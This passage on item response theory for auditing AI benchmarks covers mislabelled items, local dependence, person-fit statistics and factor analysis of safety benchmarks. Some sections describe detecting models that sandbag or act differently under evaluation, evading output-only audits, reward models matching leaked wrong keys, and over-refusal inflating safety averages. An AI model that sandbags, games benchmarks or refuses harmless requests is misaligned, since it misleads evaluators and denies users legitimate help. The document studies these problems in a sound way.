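This curve starts at c for weak models and falls to zero for strong ones. An item's score is its average log-likelihood per model with a ceiling of zero, minus the same figure with a ceiling of one. A positive score means the falling curve fits better.

Suppose the four weakest of eight models agree with the key and the four strongest don't. The best-fitting rising curve is flat at 50%, which gives an average log-likelihood of log 0.5, or −0.69. A steep falling curve can bring the average close to 0, so the item's score, which is the difference between the two, is about 0.69. If only the strongest models agree with the key, the score is negative, so the method can tell a hard item from one with a wrong key.

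Estimating the ceiling freely works less well. More than 12,000 items got estimates above 0.999, so the estimates barely distinguish those items, and the optimisation sometimes converged on a poor solution. For example, one mislabelled item got a ceiling of 0.73 although a ceiling of zero fitted it better.

The table compares this score with other ways of ranking the items. The middle column leaves out items whose best answer is debatable, and the last column counts them as errors. The last column covers 874 items because that is how many had a positive score.

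| Ranking method | Wrong keys in top 200 | Wrong or debatable keys in top 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of zero against ceiling of one | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement with the key among the ten strongest models | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Classifier trained on the four item parameters | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Low correlation with accuracy on similar items | 88.0% | 67.2% |
| Disagreement with the key among all models | 73.5% | 66.2% |
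| Low discrimination in a two-parameter fit | 72.5% | 70.9% |

Counting how many of the ten strongest models give answers that differ from the answer key works almost as well as the new score, with a difference of seven items in the top 200. The method also needs many models. Precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven, even though the smaller groups covered the same range of ability.

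These percentages depend largely on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each key and classified the key as right, wrong or debatable. Land and Bikel also checked the items with scores above 0.05 by hand, except those from GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 caught many errors but sometimes classified a debatable key as right. The more serious worry is that GPT-5.4 is itself a strong model, so it may make the same mistakes as the strong models that reject these keys. Removing it from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes that all the strong models share.

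Human review gives some independent support for the general approach. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) flagged items that correlated weakly or negatively with the rest of a benchmark. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items.

A benchmark can still have many errors after someone has fixed all the flagged items. By GPT-5.4's labels, about 3% of the items that Land and Bikel's method did not flag also had wrong or debatable answer keys. That is roughly 550 items, compared with about 710 among the items it flagged.

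### How the keys went wrong

Land and Bikel found three recurring sources of error. The most common was a mechanical rule for deciding which answer is better. RM-Bench, for example, often pairs a short, correct answer with a longer one that contains a planted mistake, to test whether models prefer style to substance. Sometimes the short answer is too short to be useful. For one programming task, the answer marked as better restates the task in a sentence, while the one marked as worse contains working code.

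Other errors came from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The answer key gives the total as 150, but the correct total is 240, which isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version.

The remaining items have no single best answer. In one maths item, two of the options differ only by a space. In another, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour, and "each hour after that is twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if every later hour costs $30, or $105 if the hourly price keeps doubling. The keyed answer is $75, but most models chose $105.

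### What repeated tries reveal

Testing each model only once on an item can hide a large misfit. Suppose ten models each have a predicted 50% chance of passing an item. All ten may pass half the time, or five may always pass while the other five always fail because they lack a piece of knowledge. With one try each, about five models pass in both cases. Every squared residual is 0.25 whether the model passes or fails, so infit and outfit are exactly 1 and do not reveal the misfit.

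The reason is that for a single pass or failure,

(y − P)² = P(1 − P) + (y − P)(1 − 2P)

The last term is zero when P is 0.5. For other values of P, infit rises when models pass items they should usually fail, or fail items they should usually pass. It mostly detects whether the real curve is flatter or steeper than the fitted one, and misses departures that are unrelated to ability.

Wang and colleagues instead ran each of nine models 40 times on every item. In the example above, they would see about 20 passes per model in the first case, and either 40 or none in the second. For N tries with k passes, the squared residual divided by its variance is (k − NP)² / [NP(1 − P)], and its expected value is approximately

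1 + Nδ² / [P(1 − P)]

where δ is the gap between the true and predicted pass rates. If the prediction is 50% and the truth is 80%, this is about 15 with 40 tries. Wang and colleagues put the single-try figure at about 1.36, but that comes from an approximation that breaks down here, since the exact value is 1.

The same sensitivity makes trivial errors look serious. If a prediction is off by only five percentage points, the statistic's expected value is 1.4 with 40 tries and 5 with 400. It therefore helps to report the gap in percentage points next to the statistic.

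Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for items on which better models do worse, using 20 tries per model on each item. They ordered six models from lowest to highest overall accuracy and found the non-decreasing sequence of pass rates that best fits each item. For example, if the models pass an item 2, 5, 16, 9, 15 and 19 times, the fourth model breaks the order, and the best-fitting sequence replaces 16 and 9 with their average, 12.5. The method flags an item if the observed counts differ from this sequence by much more than chance would explain.

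The results depended heavily on the choice of models. The method flagged 3.8% of GSM8K items with six Qwen2.5 models, 8.9% with six Qwen3 models, and 28.1% with six models from different families. The test is designed to wrongly flag no more than 5% of sound items, so 3.8% isn't evidence of any bad items. On GPQA, the method flagged 48% to 58% of items. Guessing by small models is a more likely explanation for this than wrong keys on half the items in an expert-written test. If a small model guesses the same option in all 20 tries and happens to be right, it appears to have the skill to answer the item reliably.

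That problem can be fixed with more models but not with more tries. When Hu and colleagues reduced the tries from 20 to 15, 90–98% of the decisions about which items to flag stayed the same. When they kept only three of the six models, 66–95% did.

### Items that depend on each other

Residuals can also reveal local dependence, meaning that responses to some items are related even after accounting for ability. It is common among questions about the same passage, problems built from the same template, and rewritten versions of one item.

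The usual measure of local dependence is Yen's Q3, the correlation between the residuals of two items across models. Suppose the fit gives each of 100 models a 50% chance of passing each of two items about the same passage. If 40 models pass both, 40 fail both and 20 pass only one, split evenly between the two items, Q3 is 0.6. Without local dependence, it would be close to zero.

Analysts often examine pairs with correlations above 0.2, but this cut-off has the same weakness as the infit cut-offs. With 50 models, about 8% of unrelated pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance, and with 12 models about a quarter would. A benchmark of 1,000 items has almost 500,000 pairs, so a rate of 8% would produce about 40,000 false alarms. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which had only 48 responses per prompt, compared its correlations with ones from simulated data instead of a fixed cut-off.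 *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a formal test of whether the fit would improve if a particular pair of items had its own link.

A high value also needs a plausible explanation in the content of the items. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.24 for one pair of items and −0.23 for another. After reading the questions in the second pair, the researchers decided that the negative correlation wasn't a concern.

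Strong links between items seem to be rare on AI benchmarks. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found residual correlations above 0.2 in about 1% of item pairs on HellaSwag and on ARC (a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI), and in 0.2% of pairs on GSM8K. The paper also reports an average correlation close to zero, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Fitting a model's ability makes its positive and negative residuals roughly cancel out, which keeps the average near zero even if some groups of items are closely linked.

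Local dependence can make standard errors much too small. The 100 items of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 in the earlier example gave a standard error of 0.20 for a model of ability 0. Suppose those items came from 20 passages with five questions each, and the residuals within each passage had a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the ability estimate would then be larger by a factor of

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2

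and the true standard error would be about 0.30. A gap of 0.6 between two models would look statistically significant with the smaller standard error but not with the larger one. The analyst can correct for this by treating each passage as one unit when calculating standard errors, or by keeping only one variant of each item.

Land and Bikel's results have this problem too. RM-Bench includes each answer in three styles and pairs them in different combinations, so one faulty source item can appear several times. RM-Bench accounts for 596 of the 874 items with positive scores. There are therefore fewer separate mistakes than flagged items, and the 95% precision is less certain than it would be with 200 unrelated items.

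### What a misfitting item can mean

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) lists four common flaws: a wrong key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and dependence on a skill that the benchmark isn't meant to measure. Leaked answers are a fifth possible cause. The paper's method puts suspicious items at the top of a list for review but doesn't diagnose the cause from the responses. The table shows what each cause often looks like and what other evidence would help to identify it.

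| Possible cause | Typical responses | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | Strong models agree on a different answer | Experts solve the item without seeing the key |
| Ambiguity | Strong models split between two answers | Experts defend both answers, and clearer wording removes the split |
| Second skill | Some models do unexpectedly well on all items of one type | New items that need the same skill show the same pattern |
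| Leaked answer | Some weak models pass a hard item | Those models fail a reworded version of equal difficulty |
| Faulty grader | Models fail despite giving correct answers | Someone reads and regrades the full responses |

The patterns overlap, so they aren't enough on their own to answer the question. Six of the 165 GPQA items in Land and Bikel's data had positive scores, although two independent experts had answered each item correctly before it entered the benchmark. On these items, weak models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on a tempting wrong option, but a wrong answer key would have produced the same responses.

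Grading faults are particularly easy to miss because the question and the answer key both look fine. Truong and colleagues note that finding them takes longer because reviewers have to read what the models wrote. Hu and colleagues found one in their own work, where their software had extracted the wrong reference answer from a MATH problem.

A leaked answer may produce no misfit, because if every model has seen it, the item just looks easy. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, compared the estimated difficulty of items it flagged as contaminated with that of the others. The flagged items were easier on MMLU (−0.42 against −0.06) but slightly harder on two other benchmarks, so low difficulty is a poor test for leaks. A leak that reached only some models should be easier to detect, because those models pass items that others of similar ability fail.

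### Why deleting every misfitting item is circular

An analyst could delete the items with poor fit statistics, refit, and repeat until all the remaining items fit well. Their fit would be no evidence that the benchmark measures one trait, because the analyst chose them for fitting. An algorithm by He and colleagues goes further, finding topics in course forums that fit the Rasch formula "by design". Good fit was therefore not enough to show that the topics meant anything, so the researchers also asked subject experts to interpret them.

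Deleting items can also change what the benchmark measures. Truong and colleagues prove that if a model's total score captures all the information its responses contain about its ability, no two items should be negatively correlated. They also show that sound items can be negatively correlated if the benchmark measures more than one skill. For example, a safety benchmark might have 90 harmful requests that a model should refuse and ten harmless ones that it should answer. Models that refuse too readily would pass most of the 90 and fail most of the ten. The ten would look like bad items, and deleting them would leave a benchmark on which a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

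Land and Bikel avoided part of this problem. They left out 2,864 items with low correlations when they estimated abilities, but brought them back for the item fits. Only 30% of those items had positive scores, so deleting every item with a low correlation would have removed about 2,000 that the more specific test didn't flag.

Deleting an item is safer if a reviewer has first found a specific defect, and if the reason is published along with the scores before and after. Correcting the answer key or the grader is better still, since it keeps the item. Checking the fit on models that were not used to choose the items then gives a fairer test. Leaving known errors in place can be as misleading as deleting items without a known defect. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before reviewers removed the invalid questions, and second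 from the top afterwards.

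## Check for models whose pattern of answers is improbable

An analyst can also check one model instead of one item by adding up the residuals along the model's row of the response matrix. In the five-model table at the start, B and C had the same score, but C passed the hardest item and failed one of the easiest, so a single ability estimate summarises C's responses badly. Psychometricians call a check for this kind of mismatch a person-fit test, because the test-takers were originally people.

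### The l_z statistic

Drasgow, Levine and Williams introduced l_z, one of the most popular person-fit statistics, in 1985. It is the log-likelihood of a model's responses, minus the value expected at the model's ability, divided by the standard deviation:

l_z = [l − E(l)] / SD(l)

Here l is the same log-likelihood that the ability estimate maximises. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to calculate. Each item gets a weight w = log[P/(1 − P)], which is positive if the model should pass and negative if it should fail. Then

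l − E(l) = sum of (y − P)w

and the variance of l is the sum of P(1 − P)w².

Suppose a model has predicted pass rates of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on five items. The table compares two sets of responses with the same score.

| Predicted pass rate | Weight | Set A | (y − P)w | Set B | (y − P)w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1 | 0.22 | 0 | −1.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
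| 0.3 | −0.85 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.59 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | −1.98 |
| **Sum** | | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | −5.14 |

In both sets of answers, the model scores three out of five. In set A, it passes the three easiest items, and the probability of this pattern is 20%. In set B, it passes the three hardest, and the probability is 0.045%. The statistic l_z measures how many standard deviations the log-likelihood of a pattern is above or below its expected value. The standard deviation is 1.08 for both sets, and l_z is 0.88 for set A and −4.75 for set B.

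As with infit and outfit, an item with a predicted pass rate of 50% provides no evidence of an improbable pattern, because either result is equally likely. Adaptive tests are designed to use such items, so a test that estimates ability efficiently can be nearly useless for this check. An auditor also needs items that the model should almost certainly pass and items that it should almost certainly fail.

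### Choosing a cut-off

On a long test, l_z would follow a standard bell curve if the model's true ability were known. A common cut-off is therefore −1.645, which should flag 5% of models whose responses follow the formula. On a short test, the bell curve is inaccurate. It puts the chance of a value of −4.75 or lower at about one in a million, but with the five items above, the chance is nearly one in a thousand.

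A more persistent problem is that the analyst has to estimate ability from the same responses. The estimate moves to make those responses as probable as it can, which hides some of the surprise. Sinharay shows that the correct variance on a long test is smaller than the usual one:

Var(l) − (sum of P′w)² / I

where P′ is the slope of each item's curve at the model's ability and I is the total information. In the five-item example the subtracted term is zero if the items discriminate equally, because the easy and hard items balance. The term is large on an easy benchmark. If a model has a 90% chance of passing half the items and a 70% chance of passing the rest, again with equal discriminations, it removes 80% of the variance. The cut-off of −1.645 would then flag about 0.01% of sound models instead of 5%, and would miss many unsound ones too.

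An analyst can divide by the corrected standard deviation or take the cut-off from a group of models that nobody suspects. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used such a group for 196 HarmBench items. They flagged any l_z at or below −0.87, the value that cut off the lowest 10% of 171 genuine models. On a standard normal distribution that cut-off would be −1.28, so l_z varied less among the genuine models than it would under that distribution, as expected from Sinharay's result.

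Both approaches need item parameters that reflect normal behaviour. *A Two-Step Method Based on lz\*, for Identifying Effortful Respondents* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) cites research on human test-takers in which the corrected statistic's detection rate fell from 96% to 76% as the share of careless respondents rose from 10% to 30%, because the careless responses distorted the item parameters. Chen and colleagues propose sorting the respondents first, using information such as response times, and estimating the item parameters only from those who seem to be trying. For AI models, an analyst could estimate the parameters from a trusted group of models and then test the others.

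### Models that behave differently during a test

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for models that change their behaviour when they are under evaluation. They instructed models to be more cautious than usual, either on all the items or only on some. They call this sandbagging, which usually means hiding a capability, but here means complying with fewer harmful requests than normal. HarmBench counts refusals as passes, so the misleading scores are too high.

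The auditor had no normal run of the suspect model for comparison. With the cut-off set to flag 10% of genuine models, l_z flagged 28 of 31 runs (90%) in which the change affected one category of request, and 29 of 30 runs (97%) in which it depended on a cue in the prompt. When the change affected every item, l_z flagged only 11 of 31 runs (35%).

A model that is extra cautious on only some items passes hard items among them while still failing easier ones elsewhere. Extra caution on every item raises all the pass rates together, much as higher ability would. If the two effects were identical, l_z would flag these runs no more often than genuine ones. Seven of the 11 detections came from one of the three wordings of the instruction, perhaps because that wording made the models more cautious about some requests than others.

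The test doesn't seem to need many items, since 100 worked about as well as 196 for the one wording the researchers checked. But there were only 31 runs, and even if they were independent, 28 detections would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 75% to 97%.

The false-positive rate also matters if such behaviour is rare. Suppose ten models in 1,000 change their behaviour on selected items. The test would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 99 of the other 990, so more than 90% of the flags would be false alarms. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at a model. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases.

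The study's biggest limitation is that the researchers prompted the models to behave this way rather than training them to. A model trained to mislead evaluators might vary its responses in ways that fit the formula better, and the study doesn't show that any of its tests would catch such a model.

### Comparing a model with its own past

A uniform change is easier to detect if the auditor has an earlier ability estimate for the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated ability with 40 items and flagged a run if the estimate had moved by more than the smallest change that 40 items can detect. This caught 84% of the runs with a uniform change, in which estimated ability typically rose by 1.69. Selective changes moved the estimate by only 0.24 to 0.35, so l_z is the better test for those.

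Together, the two tests caught 94–97% of the runs of each kind. But running both also gives a genuine model two chances to be flagged, and the researchers fixed the false-positive rate only for l_z. The comparison also relies on an honest baseline. If a model was already unusually cautious at the time of the earlier estimate, its ability won't appear to shift.

Ability estimates can also reveal that a company has replaced one model with another under the same name. The 134 models with complete data form 8,911 pairs, and a 40-item test could separate all but 41 of them on at least one of the eight benchmarks. To separate models with similar abilities, the researchers used a response fingerprint, which compares a model's responses item by item with those stored for the claimed model.

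The 41 pairs disagreed on a median of 1,052 of about 5,000 items. Some of those disagreements are noise. The repeat-run rates given earlier for TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer imply that a typical model would disagree with itself between runs on about 320 items, if the other six benchmarks are as stable as Do-Not-Answer. The median is far above that, but the closest pair among all 134 models disagreed on only 284 items, so a fingerprint might not separate every pair.

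In a trial, the researchers collected new responses to 500 items from each of 16 endpoints, the online addresses through which companies serve their models. The fingerprints correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They could not separate two catalogue entries, which are probably the same model under two names, because their answers differed from each other on 8.0–9.4% of items, less than the 10.0–10.2% on which they differed from their own repeat runs.

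Another endpoint disagreed with its own TruthfulQA responses from two months earlier on 33.6% of items, when the researchers expected 2.0% based on resampling. They conclude that the endpoint's behaviour had changed. This conclusion depends on the 2.0% being right for that endpoint, because repeat runs on TruthfulQA typically disagree on 25% of items, which is not far below 33.6%. Even a clear mismatch would show only that the behaviour differs, which could be due to a new model or to the same model running on different software.

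### Format and guessing in a medical benchmark

Models can also misfit without any change in how they behave under evaluation. In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 71 models 1,100 medical questions in 11 topics and estimated a separate ability for each topic. They calculated a statistic closely related to l_z for each of the 781 combinations of model and topic, and counted values below −1.96 as misfit. If the statistic followed a standard bell curve, about 20 combinations would fall below −1.96 by chance.

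Misfit occurred at all levels of ability but was more common among weak models (estimated ability below −1). In this group, most combinations with at least three passes on very hard questions (ones that fewer than 20% of models passed) fell below the cut-off. An appendix to the paper attributes this to "format brittleness", meaning that success depends more on a question's format than on its content, but the main text leaves the cause open.

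Answer format could well have contributed. The prompt told models to reply with a single letter, and a script recorded a failure if it couldn't find a clear answer. A model that knew the answer to an easy question could fail by replying in the wrong form. The weakest model, a version of CodeLlama-7B, passed 9.6% of the easy questions and 13.7% of the medium ones. Its overall accuracy was 14.8%, lower than guessing would usually give, which suggests that the script rejected many of its replies.

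But guessing alone would also make weak models misfit, because Luo and colleagues used the two-parameter formula, which lets the chance of passing fall almost to zero. Suppose a model with an ability of −1.5 answers ten questions with a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 1. Under the formula, it has a 5% chance of passing each question and a 1% chance of passing three or more. If it guesses among four options, its chance of passing three or more is 47%. Unexpected passes on hard questions lower the statistic by definition, so finding many of them among the misfitting combinations doesn't show whether format or guessing produced the passes.

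Guessing is less likely to explain the pattern in some of the stronger models. OpenAI's Codex Mini, which ranked third, passed 88.5% of the easiest questions but 98.1% of the next easiest. Someone could read its failed replies to the easiest questions and score them again with a more lenient script. If most of them were correct, their format would explain the lower score on the easiest questions.

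*Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* (2017) lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions among the reasons that people's answers misfit on ability tests. All of these can lower l_z, so misfit shows that the ability estimate summarizes the responses poorly, but it doesn't identify the cause. Sinharay recommends using person fit as evidence of fraud only alongside other evidence, such as seating charts, video or interviews. For an AI model, the other evidence could be its full replies, repeat runs and records of its training data.

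### A reward model that agrees with wrong answer keys

Sinharay also points out that l_z tests for any departure from the formula, and that a statistic designed for one particular departure may detect it better. For example, a test could use questions whose answer keys are wrong. An able model should usually give a different answer from the wrong key, so a model that often matches it may have learned the benchmark's answers.

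Land and Bikel ran this check on the items their method had flagged as mislabelled. Their 114 models included six reward models, which developers use to train other models and which score answers by how good they are likely to seem to people. On the benchmarks where a model picks the best answer to a prompt, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the answer keys flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Each agreement counted as a pass and raised the model's score.

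The benchmark items may have leaked into the model's training data, 40 million pairs of answers from public collections that overlap with the benchmarks' sources. The developers may instead have tuned the model, or chosen among versions of it, to do well on these benchmarks. The model may also have learned the mechanical rules behind many of the wrong keys. We can't tell which of these explanations apply from the responses alone, and the developers have not released the training data for this version.

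The 40-point gap is large, but RM-Bench repeats items, so the gap reflects fewer separate errors than it seems to. Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to inspect the training data, not as proof of a leak. They found no similar effect for reward models on the factual multiple-choice tests.

### What good fit can hide

A good fit doesn't show that a model was trying. If a capable model gives the same responses as a weaker one, the formula assigns it a low ability and doesn't flag its answers as improbable. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that tests based only on a model's outputs did not reliably identify models trained to underperform when they resembled weaker models.

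A model can also fit well despite having seen leaked answers. If it has memorised the whole benchmark, it passes every item, and its estimated ability rises until each pass looks almost certain. None of its responses are then surprising, so l_z doesn't reveal the leak. A partial leak is easier to spot if the model passes some leaked hard items but fails easier ones.

Detecting a complete leak requires items that the model has not seen. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' results on the original items of four benchmarks with their results on paraphrases. A model that has only memorised the original wording should do worse on the paraphrases. Paraphrasing can also make an item harder for every model, so they compared each model's gap with that of an uncontaminated model.

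They first tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark items. For models given standard training on the original test items, the gap averaged 18.7 percentage points more than the clean model's, and the method flagged six of eight models. It flagged neither of the two models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training set. On GSM8K, one of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places in the ranking when scored on the paraphrases.

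Among 47 publicly released models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, rankings on the original and paraphrased items correlated at 0.997. Xiao and Cheng conclude that leaks in this group are largely uniform, raising scores without changing the order. The correlation supports the claim about order, but it can't show that leaks raised scores, because the rankings would also match if there had been no leaks.

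The method also missed every model trained on the paraphrases, because those models had memorised the version that was supposed to be clean. Comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on newly written items of the same kind exposed the leak, with an average gap of 33 points.

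## Test how many traits the scores reflect

Items and models can also misfit because the responses depend on two traits while the item response model allows for only one. Before combining items or benchmarks into a single ability estimate, the analyst has to use the correlations across models to check how many traits the data support. If one trait explains the scores on several benchmarks, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the others.

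### Factor analysis

Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved dimensions, called factors, that would explain the correlations between benchmarks. With one factor, a model's standardised score on benchmark j is

x_j = λ_j f + e_j

Here f is the model's position on the factor, and e_j is everything specific to the benchmark, including noise. The loading λ_j is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor, and its square is the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor explains. The correlation between two benchmarks should then equal the product of their loadings. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 imply correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. If no set of loadings approximately reproduces the observed correlations, one factor isn't enough to explain them.

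The next table shows two hypothetical sets of four benchmarks, each containing two pairs of similar benchmarks. Eigenvalues, calculated from the correlations, measure how much variance lies along each dimension. They add up to the number of benchmarks, here four, so an eigenvalue of 3 means one dimension accounts for 75% of the variance.

| Correlation within pairs | Correlation between pairs | First eigenvalue | Second | Third and fourth |
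|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 each |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 each |

In both rows, the first dimension is the average of all four benchmarks and the second is the difference between the pairs.

Unrelated benchmarks also have unequal eigenvalues, because some correlate by chance. Parallel analysis allows for this by generating many tables of random numbers with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keeping a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the random ones of the same rank. With 100 models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first two eigenvalues average about 1.2 and 1.1. Parallel analysis would therefore keep two factors in the first row but only one in the second, even though its benchmarks still form two pairs. A strong first factor can leave too little variance for a real second factor to pass the test.

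These eigenvalues come from principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis but does not model noise separately. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that this version of parallel analysis tends to find too few factors. They also ran a version that focuses on the variance the benchmarks share.

Analysts also commonly use two fit indices. The RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures how far the correlations implied by the factors are from the observed ones, and a value below 0.06 is usually called a close fit. The CFI (comparative fit index) measures how much better the factor model fits than one that assumes the benchmarks are all uncorrelated, and values above 0.95 usually count as acceptable.

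None of these criteria determines what the factors are. An analyst can replace two factors with their sum and their difference without changing any predicted correlation. Names such as "reasoning" or "safety" are therefore interpretations of the loadings.

### Why good fit to the same data is weak evidence

As with extra item parameters, an extra factor can't make the best fit worse, so a better test is whether the factor helps predict results that the analyst left out of the fit.

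Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran this test with a multidimensional item response model, which gives each AI model several abilities. With two, the formula is

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two traits and a higher d makes the item easier. Under this formula, strength in one trait can make up for weakness in the other. If both discriminations are 1 and d is 0, a model with abilities of 2 and −2 has the same 50% chance as a model with two abilities of 0. That is unrealistic for an arithmetic problem in a language the model can't read.

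The researchers fitted one to four traits to the responses of 134 models on 5,055 safety items. Each time, they estimated the item parameters from four-fifths of the models and calculated the probability of the remaining fifth's responses. The table shows the average probability (a geometric mean) that the fit gave to each response, calculated from their log-likelihoods.

| Traits | Models used in the fit | Held-out models | BIC |
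|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 69.3% | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 70.5% | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 71.3% | 68.4% | 582,976 |

Each extra trait helps noticeably for the models used in the fit and improves the AIC. For held-out models, the second trait adds 1.4 points, the third 0.7 and the fourth only 0.2. The BIC is lowest with two traits. Held-out prediction clearly rules out one trait but doesn't single out three, because it was still improving slightly at four, the largest number the researchers tried.

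*AI Cartography* shows that fit indices can mislead. It compared six possible structures for the responses of more than 4,000 models on six capability benchmarks. The most flexible structure had the best RMSEA, at 0.04, against 0.05 for a simpler alternative. But on held-out responses, the flexible structure had a 0.77 probability of ranking a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure, compared with 0.95 for the simpler one. Flexible structures also fitted well when the paper assigned items to benchmarks at random, so a good fit didn't show that the benchmark labels meant anything.

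A trait can improve held-out prediction even if it is of no interest. For example, if near-copies of the same model are in both the fitting data and the held-out data, a factor that only describes their family will help to predict the held-out data.

### What eight safety benchmarks have in common

For their main analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a simpler method, a factor analysis of the correlations between the 134 models' separate abilities on the eight benchmarks.

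| Factors | Variance explained | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | Very poor fit (RMSEA 0.32) |
| 2 | 69% | CFI of 0.88, below the usual threshold; the principal-component version of parallel analysis chooses this number |
| 3 | 77% | CFI of 0.97; the shared-variance version of parallel analysis chooses this number |

The RMSEA never indicated a close fit, a known problem with so few benchmarks. The researchers use three factors but say the only robust finding is that at least two are needed.

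The first factor, called refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, at the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer form a truthfulness factor, which is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01). AdvBench and Health-ORSC form a factor called contextual harm, which correlates with refusal strictness at 0.65.

Refusal strictness has the strongest support, since abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89. The other two factors each depend on one pair of benchmarks, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.58, and their names describe only one benchmark in each pair. Do-Not-Answer rewards refusing harmful requests rather than telling the truth, and AdvBench also tests plain refusal. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by matching strings of text, which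 may explain part of their correlation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the names summarise the loadings and may not describe real traits.

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that validating safety benchmarks against one another makes little sense because they target different kinds of harm and not a single competence. The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench suggests that this claim is too strong for those two, but the claim is fair for the eight benchmarks together.

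### What a plain average cancels

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.89 with each other, and correlations of −0.77 and −0.67 with OR-Bench-Hard scores. The average of the three correlations is −0.18. Stricter models tend to score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the three scores cancels out much of the difference between strict and lenient models.

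Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the effect by estimating this average from 25 adaptively chosen items. The resulting model ranking correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from all the items. They then reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request raised the score. The average correlation between the three benchmarks rose to 0.78, and the correlation between the two rankings rose to 0.96. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard in the average of all eight benchmarks raised the correlation for 25 random items from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger gain than any of their methods for choosing items achieved.

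The reversed average measures strictness more precisely, but it isn't a better safety score, because a model can raise it by refusing harmless requests. The next table compares three hypothetical models on six benchmarks. Five reward refusing harmful requests and one rewards answering harmless ones, the same split as in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' set.

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Plain average of six | Average with the last benchmark reversed | Average giving both goals equal weight |
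|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 50% |
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Selective | 80% | 85% | 81% | 69% | 82.5% |

The model that refuses everything ranks first on the plain average, only because five of the six benchmarks reward refusals, and last when the two goals are weighted equally. The data don't determine which weights to use. That depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with an unnecessary refusal, which may differ between a chemistry assistant and a homework helper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the separate abilities and justifying the weights in any combined score.

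### Is a higher score always safer?

Strictness is more a tendency, or propensity, than a capability. A model can refuse too much as well as too little, whereas extra mathematical ability rarely does harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues cite *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) as applying item response theory to propensities.

Monotonicity is the assumption that a higher position on the trait never makes success less likely. It can hold for harmful requests alone, but it fails if success means both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Suppose a model with a strictness of −2 refuses a harmful request half the time, and a model with a strictness of 2 refuses a harmless one half the time. With a discrimination of 2, the chances are as follows.

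| Strictness | Refuses the harmful request | Answers the harmless request | Gets both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| −2 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 100% | 2% | 2% |

The best position is in the middle. A developer who moved a model from 0 to 4 would raise its refusal score by two points and make it nearly useless for harmless requests that look harmful.

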